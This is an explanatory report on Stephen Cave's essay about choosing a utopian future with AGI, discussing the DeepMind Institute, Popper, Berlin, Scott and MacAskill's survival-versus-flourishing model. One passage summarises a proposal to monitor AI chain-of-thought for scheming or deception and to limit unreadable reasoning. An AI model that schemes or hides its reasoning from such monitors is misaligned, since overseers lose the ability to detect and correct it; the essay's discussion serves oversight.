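# "Principles for a New Utopianism": Stephen Cave's DeepMind Institute essay on choosing a future with AGI

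## What is the essay, and who published it?

*Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) is an essay by the philosopher Stephen Cave on what people should want from artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do all the thinking a human brain can do). Cave argues that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. He thinks societies need visions of utopia as well as ways to avert an apocalypse, and that AGI could help establish the conditions in which people flourish, meaning that their lives go well as a whole. His principles make up a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope that draws lessons from the turmoil of the twentieth century.

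Cave wants a "pragmatic utopianism", a slightly odd pairing, since people usually call a plan "utopian" when they think it will never work and they would choose a more pragmatic one. The essay has three parts, headed "Trouble in paradise", "Principles for a new utopianism" and "Building a utopian agenda", so he means the attitude to lead to a programme of some kind.

The thesis is conditional and does not predict when, or whether, AGI will arrive. Cave could be right that AGI would force a choice on people even if it is decades away. The thesis does assume that people can choose how AGI transforms their societies, and that it would not change every society in the same way regardless of what people there wanted. A technological determinist (someone who thinks technology shapes society far more than the reverse) would reject that assumption without disputing any claim about AGI itself. The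 urgency comes mostly from the people who published the essay, and a reader who expects AGI in a hundred years can accept the whole thesis without feeling any.

### Stephen Cave

Cave is Academic Director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre concerned with AI, and Co-Director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, both at the University of Cambridge. His byline lists no job at Google.

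Cave researches the philosophy and ethics of technology, particularly AI, robotics and life extension, according to an undated biography page, *Stephen Cave*. His book *Immortality* (2012) was a New Scientist book of the year, and in 2023 he wrote again about whether anyone should want to live forever. He co-edited the collections *AI Narratives*, *Feminist AI* and *Imagining AI*. He writes for the Guardian and the Atlantic, advises governments, and has served as a British diplomat.

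Cave's background is more relevant here than an author's usually is. Living forever is one of the oldest promises in utopian thinking, and two of his edited collections deal with how people have imagined intelligent machines. He has studied people's hopes and stories, which is a sensible background for an essay about which future to want. It gives him no special authority on when AGI will arrive or what it will be able to do, so the reader has to look to the publisher for that.

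### The DeepMind Institute

The DeepMind Institute (DMI) is a platform for essays about a world with AGI. Researchers from Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, started it. From what it has made public so far, it looks more like a magazine than a research institute, because it has a managing editor and publishes essays.

Three senior Google figures direct the DeepMind Institute. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) gives their posts. Shane Legg, the managing editor, is a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist. Demis Hassabis, also a co-founder, is chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. James Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society.

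The directors say they started the platform because society needs broad discussion before it can reach a consensus on how to handle AGI. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that they also want to make difficult academic research accessible to the public and show a diversity of perspectives. In their introductory essay, they warn that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and elsewhere "will not always agree" and will probably change their minds as evidence comes in.

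A disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute's home page describes the essays as conversation starters that reflect each author's own ideas and research and "should not be read as Google's official view". Cave's essay therefore should not be quoted as company policy. But the platform is not independent. Google executives run it, one of them edits it, and a company trying to build AGI has an interest in hopeful accounts of it.

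The metadata of the essay's web page lists its publication date as 4 September 2026 and its last modification as Wednesday 16 September, the day the institute launched. Most likely the editors created the page on the earlier date and opened the whole site on the later one, in which case the public could first read the essay on 16 September. A public argument about slowing AI down broke out between the two dates. The earlier date suggests that Cave did not write the essay as a reply to that argument, though he or the editors could have revised it up to the day of the launch.

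Cave's was one of four essays that appeared alongside the directors' introduction. The other three are considerably more technical:

- *The case for reasoning transparency*, by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, is about keeping AI reasoning readable. Many current models write out a "chain of thought", a running text of their working, before they answer, and people can monitor that text for signs of scheming or deception.
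- *Economic policy for AGI*, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, is an evaluation of eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that advanced AI might cause.
- *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, by Hassabis, is a proposal for testing the most capable models. Hassabis had first posted it on X.

24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026) describes quite specific demands in two of these. Shah and Dragan worry about new model designs that do more of their reasoning in a form people cannot read. They suggest limiting how much step-by-step computation a model can do this way, or requiring developers to prove that a less readable system is just as controllable. Hassabis wants a standards body led by the United States. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the scheme worked,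 passing the tests could become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the country. The body would begin by designing its tests with the companies, then move to independent, undisclosed tests so that laboratories could not tune their models to them.

Unlike these, Cave's essay is about what a good society with AGI would look like. The others are about ways to keep AI under control or soften its effects on the economy, and a reader could agree with every proposal in them without having a view on that question.

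The list has grown since. In one addition, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, published on 24 September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) propose that AGI may come through societies of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, whose combined capacities exceed those of any one model, rather than as a single general-purpose mind. They liken this to earlier transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, which were also highly social. If they are right, deciding "what transformations we want" is largely a matter of rules and institutions for a mixed population of people and machines, and much less of giving one very clever machine the right instructions.

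### What the directors mean by AGI, and how near they think it is

Constantin reports that, in the introductory essay, the directors define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Under this definition, a system could outdo the best specialists in several sciences and still not count as AGI because it failed at something most people find easy. The definition covers only cognition, not consciousness, a robot body, or effects on jobs and incomes.

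That last omission matters for Cave's conditional because the directors define AGI by what a machine can do. Whether such a machine transforms how people live depends on what the systems cost, who owns them, what the law permits and how quickly people adopt them. Society might exercise the choice Cave says it must make by shaping these conditions.

The directors expect AGI soon but do not think it has arrived. They write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, and add, without giving a year, that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon." Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, which is consistent with the forecast because the definition of AGI is so demanding. The forecast deserves some caution because people building AGI have more reason than outsiders to talk it up, though they also know more about what is coming. Even a reader who discounts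 it heavily might want to think beforehand about what future to aim for, because large social choices tend to take a long time.

### Utopia and utopianism

A utopia is an imagined society much better than the present one. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 as the name of a fictional island, punning on Greek roots that can suggest "no place" (*ou-topos*) or "good place" (*eu-topos*). More's islanders hold property in common and work six hours a day. They also keep slaves and need official permission to travel. Scholars still argue over how much of this More was recommending. At the end of the book the narrator, who shares More's name, says he would like to see many of the island's features in his own society but doesn't really expect to.

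The definition of utopia here uses "much better" rather than "perfect", so someone can describe a utopia and still admit to being wrong about parts of it. That humility is harder for someone who claims to know the perfect society, since any departure from the plan would have to be a loss. Some philosophers who write about the long-run future use "utopia" even more loosely, for any profoundly good future, without describing its laws or customs.

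Utopianism is the practice of using such pictures to guide thought or action. A novelist might invent a country without money to make readers notice how money affects them, or a government might try to abolish money by decree. Both are utopianism in this sense, but only the government could ruin people's lives by it, and much of the suspicion of the word comes from governments that acted on their pictures.

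### September 2026

The institute opened during an argument about how fast the AI industry should move. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals in AI, said that companies must slow the release of frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time), though he did not call for a pause. When the Financial Times asked Legg about the idea, he called it "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", and said that the capabilities of AI must not outpace the controls that keep it safe. Constantin describes this as far from a commitment, but it is notable that Legg, as managing editor of a rival company's new platform, did not dismiss the proposal.

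Other industry leaders backed parts of Amodei's call that same week, according to 24matins. In his own launch essay, Hassabis allows for a coordinated slowdown among frontier developers if the situation requires one. The directors' introduction lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and also includes a possible loss of control over future systems that improve themselves.

Some of the disagreement the directors promised appeared on the first day. Curi writes that calls for international cooperation on AI, including with America's biggest adversary, have reached "a fever pitch". Manyika told her that he did not know how to think about safety country by country, because everybody will use the technology. Hassabis's standards body, by contrast, would be led by one country and could end up controlling access to that country's market. Manyika starts with the whole world and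 Hassabis with one country, but their positions are not strictly incompatible, because an American body might be a first step towards an international one.

The wider public conversation was less nuanced. Writing in the British magazine Prospect, the philosopher Sasha Mudd saw humanity facing two incompatible visions of the future: a grand Silicon Valley utopia and a disaster beyond comprehension (Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*). Cave's essay does not fit neatly into either camp, because he takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously and starts from it, but still wants utopian visions, though humbler ones than the word usually suggests.

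## Why would preventing disaster not be enough?

A society could avoid every catastrophe that people fear from AGI and still turn out unjust or just disappointing. Cave's argument for also wanting a utopia is roughly as follows. The lines marked "stated" are his, and those marked "supplied" fill gaps in the argument, though he might word them differently.

1. AGI will transform society. (*Stated, but only as an "if".*)
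2. Choices that people make beforehand can affect how it does so. (*Supplied.*)
3. If people have no aim of their own, companies competing in markets and people who already hold power will make those choices for them. (*Supplied.*)
4. Some futures without a catastrophe are much better than others. (*Supplied.*)
5. So averting apocalypse is not enough, and people must decide which transformations they want. (*Stated.*)
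6. People cannot decide that well without some picture of a much better society. (*Supplied.*)
7. So societies need visions of utopia too. (*Stated.*)

### Will AGI transform society?

People who expect AI to transform society usually argue by analogy with the industrial revolution. Steam engines replaced some human manual labour with something cheaper and more powerful. The bloggers Rudolf and Florence expect AI that replaces much of human mental labour to change society about as much, but they are less sure that the change would be good.

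One objection is that intelligence isn't what holds progress back. Scientists have to observe many facts about the world, some over long periods, and even many superhuman intellects couldn't deduce them by reasoning alone. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) takes this objection seriously but thinks that AI far more capable than people would remove many of the bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

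A more suspicious reader will point out that AI companies benefit from the prediction. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, promises to transform society are central to the pitch to investors. That is a good reason to discount what AI companies say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since people selling railway shares also exaggerated and railways still changed society a great deal.

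### Can people steer it?

In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that the transformations new technology would bring were not predictable and that most first guesses about them were wrong. He thought safety could come only from day-to-day judgement, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". If he was right, people who now try to choose the transformations they want from AGI are probably considering the wrong possibilities.

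Steering doesn't always take much foresight, though. Nielsen points out that a technology's danger depends partly on what people develop before it. Building a working missile shield before many countries have long-range missiles leads to a different world than building it afterwards, and people can prefer one order to the other without predicting the whole century.

Some people who build AI think humans can no longer choose how it turns out. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". This is an odd claim from someone helping to bring it about. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks and found the view fairly common there, which is weak evidence of what AI developers believe and doesn't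 show that they are right. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats inevitability as a story that technology's "prophets" promote, along with the claim that only they can keep everyone safe.

### What happens if nobody chooses?

Nobody planned the industrial revolution, and people ended up far better off. Rudolf and Florence attribute this partly to luck. Industrialisation happened to make a country's power depend on a large, educated and prosperous middle class, so rulers who wanted power had a selfish reason to let their people prosper. Rudolf and Florence don't know what the winning strategy would be in an AI economy. If a government no longer depended on its citizens' work, it could neglect them with little harm to itself, and the industrial revolution would then be a poor guide to what to expect.

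Nielsen is gloomier. He thinks that under "our existing institutions of technocratic capitalism" someone will probably discover a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage. He offers this as an opinion and doesn't argue for it in detail. If he is right, even someone who cares only about survival has a reason to want different institutions.

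The third premise is fairly convincing for public questions, because a customer can't buy a fairer distribution of power or a rule about which decisions AI may take. It is much less convincing for ordinary goods and services, where millions of people buy what they want and often know better than a committee with a vision. A shared aim also doesn't protect people if the powerful get to write it.

### Survive first and choose later

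Someone can accept all of this and still believe that thinking about utopias should wait. Extinction is permanent, but people who survive a mediocre century could improve on it later, probably knowing more than people do now about ethics and what is possible.

The philosopher Toby Ord built a strategy on this idea in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security?*, a forum post made up mostly of quotations from the book, lists the strategy's three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving humanity's potential. Existential security means that the risk of losing humanity's whole future "is low and stays low". It has to stay low because small risks add up. If the risk were one in a thousand every year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand.

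You On AI Field Guide's *The Long Reflection* describes the long reflection as a deliberate pause, perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would consider what kind of future to build before locking one in. The main reason to pause is that people today are probably wrong about something comparable to slavery, which earlier generations were confident about, so they would do well not to make their present opinions permanent. A few centuries is also a short delay for a species that might last for millions of years. Even so, Ord said in the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice* that thinking about how good the future could be is what really motivates him.

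Ord is probably right about any choice that can wait. But a long reflection is hard to fit in if AGI comes first, because its developers would have to give it some values and couldn't put that off for three hundred years. If they managed to build an AGI that shared human aims, it could speed up much of the reflection, so people would need to do a good part of their thinking before it existed.

### Lock-in

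Early decisions might also be very hard to undo. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines lock-in as some feature of the world, typically a bad one, becoming stable for centuries, millennia or longer. The post traces the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005.

Another philosopher, William MacAskill, thinks several routes to lock-in could open within the lifetimes of people now alive. In a forum post, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better?*, he lists institutions enforced by AGI, global power concentrated in a few hands, large-scale space settlement, people who never die, the design of new kinds of beings in large numbers, and lasting changes that beings make to themselves. He isn't very confident that these things will happen. Still, in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he expects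 the variance in the future's value, a measure of how much is still undecided about how good the future will be, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

Lock-in can happen gradually. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines a world government whose leaders can entrench themselves for a limited time. If they use that time to find ways to stay in power longer, and do the same with each extension, their rule could become permanent. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

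*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, another forum post, accepts that the effects of such events could depend on early choices and last a very long time, but argues that there is no evidence people can predict whether those effects will be good. Immortality might fix one generation's values in place for ever, but people today still wouldn't know whether to speed it up or delay it. The objection is a good one for immortality and space settlement, but weaker for permanent dictatorship, which most people can safely predict would be bad.

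A supporter of putting survival first could also count lock-in as a disaster. *What is existential security?* describes the goal as protecting humanity's long-term potential, and a permanent tyranny would destroy that without killing anyone. So lock-in is a reason to take some steps early, but many of those steps keep options open, and people can take them without agreeing on a utopia.

### How much is there to gain beyond survival?

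Lock-in matters more if the futures people could get stuck with differ a lot in value. In the essay series *Better Futures*, partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that they do, and that improving the future may therefore matter more than making survival more likely.

His model has two quantities. *Surviving* (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* (F) is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If a future after such a loss counts as worth nothing, the expected value of the future is approximately S × F.

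MacAskill puts survival somewhat above 80% and the value of a surviving future below 10%. The table starts from those two round numbers.

| | Survival (S) | Value if people survive (F) | Expected value (S × F) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | |
| Ten points more survival | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Ten points more value | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
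| Best feasible value | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

If humanity has an 80% chance of survival (S), and the future is expected to achieve 10% of its potential value if we survive (F), then raising F by ten percentage points does eight times as much good as raising S by ten. The ratio is S divided by F, so it is large whenever survival is likely and the expected future is poor. With these figures, raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

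The result depends almost entirely on the model's assumptions. The comparison treats ten points of either quantity as equally easy to gain. If ten points of survival took less than an eighth as much effort as ten points of the other, they would be the better choice. The model also puts all good things on one scale and assumes that the two quantities are independent.

The risk of catastrophe and the value of the future probably aren't independent. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best. The badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. These average to the starting point's 20% risk and 10% value. But most preventable catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so a person who prevents one has a 95% chance of living there, and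 the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. Survival work would then be about five times less valuable than the table suggests.

The figure of 10% is the most questionable part. If someone thinks survival has a 50% chance and a surviving future would be worth 80% of the best, improving the odds of survival matters more. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a low figure partly by treating value as a product of several factors, so that middling results on each give a poor result overall. A future that scored 60% on each of five factors would be worth about 8% of the best. They also measure against an extremely high standard. MacAskill writes that people asked to picture utopia might describe a society like today's without its most glaring flaws, which could still fall far short of the best feasible future. A reader who would be delighted with that society should probably put F much higher,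 which would shrink the eightfold advantage.

MacAskill also guesses that work on improving the future is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. One company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for research on controlling AI, but setting rules for AI rights or the use of space requires regulation, often international, and some people will oppose it out of self-interest. The work may also take years to produce results, so it looks more worthwhile if AGI is at least three years away. That is a difficulty for a utopian essay on a platform whose directors expect AGI soon.

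On the other hand, he guesses that such work is 10 to 100 times more neglected. The US government values a life at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people feel nearly as much urgency about improving the future if humanity survives. This partly supports the third premise, since neither voters nor customers are likely to demand a better future unprompted.

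MacAskill thinks these two factors roughly cancel out. He also puts the scale of the problem at around 100 times that of survival, so his figures, taken literally, would make improving the future far more important than ensuring survival. He claims only that improving the future is of at least comparable importance, which suggests that he doesn't rely heavily on the figures. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he says that the whole case depends on the concrete actions people can take, and that the ones he lists have not yet been deeply vetted.

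### Does anyone need a picture of utopia?

MacAskill agrees with Cave up to this point, but then somewhat complicates Cave's case. He thinks people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today "would be a great mistake". He would aim for a state of the world from which society could steer itself towards a very good future, whatever that turned out to be. This approach doesn't require a utopia, and neither do von Neumann's small decisions or Karl Popper's advice to fight definite evils rather than pursue ideals.

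Rudolf and Florence think people should describe the future they hope for anyway. They observe that hopes for AI have shrunk as the technology has come closer, partly because those who expect extinction focus on avoiding it and partly because people in policy don't want to look weird. They also worry that constant talk of catastrophe could help cause one, since AI models learn from what people write about AI. Their evidence for this is slight, and includes the myth of Oedipus and the story that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, became interested in AI through one of the best-known people warning against it. At most, the Altman story shows that warning people about something can attract them to it, which doesn't make hopeful visions any safer.

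"Principles for a New Utopianism" is more persuasive on the question of what people would do if AI met all their basic needs and nobody had to work. They might spend the time with those they love, become very good at something, or scroll on their phones all day. No one in that society would be starving or oppressed, so a list of evils to fight would offer little guidance on how to arrange its schools, cities or working week. Anyone designing those would need some idea of a good life, even if it fell well short of a complete utopia.

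## What went wrong with the utopias of the twentieth century?

Cave can learn from the disasters of the twentieth century only if people can remove what caused them. If wanting a much better society is enough to cause disaster, nobody should try to build one again, however humbly. But if the disasters came from something people combined with that goal, such as a rigid plan or unlimited power, a new utopianism could do without it.

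Critics of utopia usually have communist governments in mind. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise China and collectivise its farms within a few years, killed tens of millions of people. The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities in 1975 to build a classless farming society, and at least a fifth of the population died in under four years. Many critics add Nazi Germany, whose ideal society excluded most of humanity. But utopianism doesn't explain everything that went wrong in the century. Nobody fought the First World War to build a perfect society, and without that war Lenin and Hitler probably wouldn't have come to power.

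The best-known critics disagree about the cause. Karl Popper blamed the attempt to plan a whole society, Isaiah Berlin blamed the belief in a perfect one, and James C. Scott blamed powerful planners who didn't understand what they were replacing.

### Popper and the blueprint

Popper was an Austrian-born philosopher mainly interested in nature rather than politics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand, which he thought was the best-governed country in the world, according to China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies*. He believed that scientists learn by testing their theories and dropping those that fail, and he wanted governments to treat their policies the same way.

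Popper's target was the blueprint utopia, a fixed and detailed plan for a whole society. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, he argues that sensible people can arrive at such a plan by reasoning that looks faultless. They reason that an action is rational if it serves some end well, so rational politics must first settle its ultimate end, the ideal state, and then plan the historical path towards it. Popper calls this way of thinking "utopianism", a much narrower use of the word than the ordinary one.

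He thinks the blueprint leads to violence for two reasons. First, science can't establish which ideal society is right, just as people can use physics to work out how to build a plough or an atomic bomb but not whether they should. People who want different societies therefore can't always settle the matter by argument. But the plan needs a single aim, so its supporters have to win over their rivals or crush them. Second, the work takes decades, and people change their minds in that time. If the aim changes halfway, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one, and the sacrifices will have been for nothing. Planners who want to prevent this will turn to propaganda and then to suppressing criticism.

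Chapter 9 of *The Open Society* explains why such planners also stop learning. Rebuilding a society upsets many people for a long time, so the planners have to ignore many complaints, and they dismiss reasonable ones along with the unreasonable. Even a kind dictator would struggle to find out whether a policy was helping, because few people would dare to say it wasn't.

Changing everything at once also makes mistakes hard to trace. Suppose a government merges all the farms, replaces prices with quotas and moves a million farmers to the cities in the same year, and the harvest falls by a third. Officials in charge of each policy can blame the other policies or the weather, and there is no unchanged region to compare with.

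Popper's alternative is piecemeal engineering, or reform by small, reversible steps aimed at specific evils. A government might try a new kind of insurance or a change to the penal code, see what happens, and drop it if it fails. Popper wanted governments to guarantee everyone a minimum income, build hospitals against epidemics and fight illiteracy as they fight crime, which were bold proposals in 1947. He also saw no reason why an international court and police force shouldn't work, and said he had no objection to political ideals as such.

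He prefers evils as targets because people can agree on them more easily. Someone who is poor or ill can describe what it is like, and others can check, whereas people know ideal goods only from the dreams of "our poets and prophets". This argument is convincing for epidemics but less so for unemployment and inequality. Nearly everybody dislikes unemployment, but economists and voters have very different ideas about how to cure it, and some people don't consider inequality an evil at all.

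Popper also says that no generation should suffer for the happiness of later ones. Each later generation will be just as temporary as the present one, so a rule of sacrificing the present to the future would apply to each in turn, and nobody would ever benefit. He adds, with little argument, that a larger number of future generations doesn't strengthen the case for sacrifice. MacAskill, by contrast, gives the far future great weight partly because there could be so much of it. Popper's objection works well against a sacrifice that every generation has to repeat, but less well against a one-time sacrifice, such as burying nuclear waste properly, that mostly helps people who aren't born yet.

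The argument seems weakest in its step from disagreement to force. Voters disagree about ultimate ends all the time and hold elections anyway. Sweden's Social Democrats described the country they wanted as a "people's home", governed almost without a break from 1932 to 1976, and left office when they lost. Popper could rightly reply that a party facing elections can't carry out a fixed plan for fifty years. But then the danger comes from refusing to change the plan, and a party can have a picture of a better society and still be willing to change its plan. Sweden is an imperfect example, however, because its doctors sterilised about 60,000 people over the same period, many of them under pressure, and elections did not stop this for decades.

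Some reforms also can't be made in small steps. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in one night in 1967, and it could not have safely tried the change with a tenth of its drivers first. AGI may involve decisions of this kind, with the added risk of lock-in. Popper's method offers little help with such decisions beyond a good reason to avoid them where possible.

### Berlin and the perfect society

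Berlin's objection would hold even if the planners were patient, peaceful and well informed. Berlin, a British philosopher and historian of ideas, opposed "political extremism and ideological fanaticism" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Isaiah Berlin*). In *On the pursuit of the ideal* (1988), he attributes three assumptions to much of Western thought since Plato: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a reliable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Someone who accepts all three can believe in a perfect society, because the true answers about how to live would together describe it.

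Berlin rejected the last assumption. He credited Machiavelli with showing him that the virtues of a strong Roman republic, such as boldness and a readiness to be ruthless, don't combine with Christian humility and forgiveness. Schneiderman (2014) quotes a passage in which Berlin gives more everyday examples. He says that justice isn't fully compatible with mercy, nor spontaneity with careful planning, and that although knowledge is good, learning that one has an incurable disease doesn't make one happier or freer.

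This view, called value pluralism, holds that there are many real goods, which can conflict and have no single correct ranking. It isn't relativism, since a pluralist can say that slavery is wrong and mercy is good everywhere. For this reason, as Letras Libres (2016) explains, Berlin thought a perfect society without friction was incoherent as an ideal as well as impossible in practice. Similarly, no builder, however skilled, could make a house that was both the most private and the most open in the street.

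Pluralism rules out a single perfect society, even if "perfect" means only the best balance of goods, because a best balance requires a ranking. It still allows many societies far better than any today. One might have more freedom and another more equality, and if pluralism is true, neither has to be better than the other, nor do they have to be exactly equal in value. People could reasonably want either, or want different ones in different places, which is close to the framework of many communities that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed.

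Berlin worried most about what people do when they believe in perfection. If a government could make everyone happy, just and free for ever, almost any number of deaths might seem justified. Berlin borrowed the old saying about eggs and omelettes, and observed that the leaders go on breaking eggs while "the omelette remains invisible". Under pluralism, the goal is less valuable, since every society gives up something, and less permanent, since people who miss what they gave up may want to change things.

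Pluralism doesn't rule out every sacrifice. Someone could accept it and still think a thousand deaths would be worth it for a society that was excellent but not perfect. Berlin's observation about the omelette is a stronger objection to that view. The deaths come first and are certain, while the benefit comes later and depends on a prediction about a whole society, and people have usually got such predictions wrong.

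Berlin's alternative was deliberately modest. People would make compromises between goods, which they would have to keep adjusting, and give priority to avoiding extreme suffering. In Philosophy Break's summary, the arrangements should prevent any person or party from taking total power and imposing its utopia on everyone else. Berlin admitted that this wouldn't inspire many young idealists. It is also harder to achieve than it sounds, and many countries have not managed it.

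### Scott and the Tanzanian villages

Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist, was more interested in what planners can see. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he argues that governments simplify the places they rule in order to count, tax and manage them. In one of his examples, German foresters from the late eighteenth century onward replaced old mixed woods with straight rows of a single kind of tree, because these were easy to measure and cut. The first crop did very well, but the second often did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil healthy, none of which they had recorded in their tables.

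A simplification like this does limited damage if the people affected can refuse it. Scott thought the great disasters needed both "epistemic arrogance and authoritarian power", in the words of Understanding Society's *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010). The arrogance was too much confidence that scientific principles could organize human life. His cases include Soviet collectivisation, the planned capital city of Brasília, and the resettlement of rural Tanzania in the 1970s.

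Tanzania is the most useful of these examples for judging a hopeful utopianism, because the ideal was attractive and the man behind it was not a monster. Julius Nyerere, the country's first president, wanted peasants to live together in villages, farm some of their land in common and share schools, clinics and clean water. He called this *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood". In the 1960s he insisted that people should join voluntarily, but most did not. In late 1973 he announced that the whole rural population had to live in villages by the end of 1976.

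According to Scott, the government moved at least five million people, roughly a third of the population. He calls it the largest forced resettlement in independent Africa up to that time. Officials picked many of the sites along main roads, where they could reach and supervise people easily, and laid out the houses in straight lines. Soldiers and militia helped move people, and in some places they burned or pulled down the old houses so that nobody could go back.

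Those old houses had been scattered for good reasons. Soil and rainfall varied over short distances, so families spread their crops over several plots and moved their animals around. That way, a failure in one place did not ruin them. On an official's map, this looked like disorder. According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages were on semi-arid land that could not support permanent farming. Many farmers now had long walks to their fields and couldn't guard their crops from animals. Crowding people and cattle together also wore out the land near the villages.

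Tanzania had to import large amounts of food between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere remarked that the 1.2 billion shillings this cost would have bought a cow for every family. The villages were only part of the cause, since there was also a drought and the price of oil rose steeply. Some villagers got a school or a clinic for the first time. Scott considers the scheme mild compared with Soviet collectivisation, partly because the Tanzanian state was weak and Nyerere wasn't willing to copy Stalin.

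The case supports Popper's main point, because Nyerere turned to force when persuasion failed. But the government largely stopped insisting on communal farming within a few years, so it could correct itself to some extent. The case also illustrates Berlin's conflict of goods, since bringing families close enough to share a clinic meant moving them away from their land.

Sadly, voluntary communal villages already existed. Peasants in the southern Ruvuma region had set them up in the 1960s, and they were doing fairly well. The ruling party shut down the peasants' association at the end of the decade because it was outside the party's control. This suggests that the problem was less the idea of communal villages than who got to decide on them.

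AGI could weaken Scott's objection by giving planners more information, but it wouldn't remove it. A system that could study every field from satellite pictures and soil samples would have warned Nyerere's officials about the semi-arid land, and would probably have prevented some of the hunger. But farmers also knew what they cared about, which risks they would accept and what they would do if somebody moved them. Some of that knowledge doesn't exist until people face the choice. Better information wouldn't settle Berlin's conflicts between goods at all.

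### Defences of utopia

Several writers accept much of this history and still defend utopias, mostly by arguing that a utopia need not be a blueprint. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), the British sociologist Ruth Levitas treats utopia as a way of thinking with three parts. The first is to identify the picture of a good society implicit in existing policies and promises. The second is to ask what kind of people such a society would need and produce, and the third is to imagine its institutions in enough detail that others can criticise them.

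Levitas's method is easy to apply to AI. Suppose a company promises every child a tireless private tutor. The promise assumes a society in which learning mainly means an individual acquiring skills. That society might produce very able people who have had little practice at getting along with classmates, and a critic could then ask what schools would be for. Because this exercise doesn't require anyone to change how they live, Levitas avoids Popper's objection almost completely, but her method is limited because discussing good societies doesn't bring one about.

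In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright looked for existing institutions that work on better principles than the society around them. He asked of each proposal whether it was desirable, whether it would work as intended, and whether people could achieve it starting from present conditions. One of his main examples is the budget of Porto Alegre, a city in southern Brazil, where residents met in local assemblies to help decide what the city should build. A review in the magazine Dissent, *Erik Olin Wright's Envisioning Real Utopias*, mocks his diagrams and fussy terminology.

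The mockery doesn't refute the idea, which is fairly close to Popper's proposal to try something on a modest scale and watch what happens. Unlike Popper's, it starts from a good that people want more of instead of an evil. Later city governments in Porto Alegre let the assemblies weaken, which is disappointing, but nobody starved as a result. It is still unclear whether such projects can grow. One city's budget provides little evidence about how to run a national economy, and even less about how to run one in which machines do most of the work.

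The newest defence of utopia, Albertson and Blakely's *Utopia for Our Century* (2026), looks to Thomas More for a politics of hope. In the Political Theology Network's *Integral Utopianism* (2026), Albertson and Blakely take up the political theorist Duncan Bell's argument that Popper, Berlin and Friedrich Hayek, reacting to Stalinism and Nazism, stretched the word "utopia" to mean a dangerous disease of political thinking. They say that in their own book they ask why people make utopias and where real ones exist today.

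McManus (2026), in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, a mostly admiring review of the book, describes the outlook as hope without guarantees. As an example, he picks out an argument in More's *Utopia* between a lawyer who wants harsh punishment for thieves and Raphael Hythloday, a traveller who has seen the island. Hythloday replies that England makes people thieves by keeping them poor, then punishes them for stealing. The island, where people share property, has less crime and milder punishments. The lawyer considers himself a realist, but his policy doesn't produce the order he says he wants.

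Albertson and Blakely add that hanging thieves and the divine right of kings once seemed self-evident and have since vanished. These examples are a good reason to distrust anyone who calls present arrangements permanent, but they are weak evidence that utopias helped end the old ones. English courts kept sentencing thieves to death for about three centuries after More's book, and much of the reform was piecemeal.

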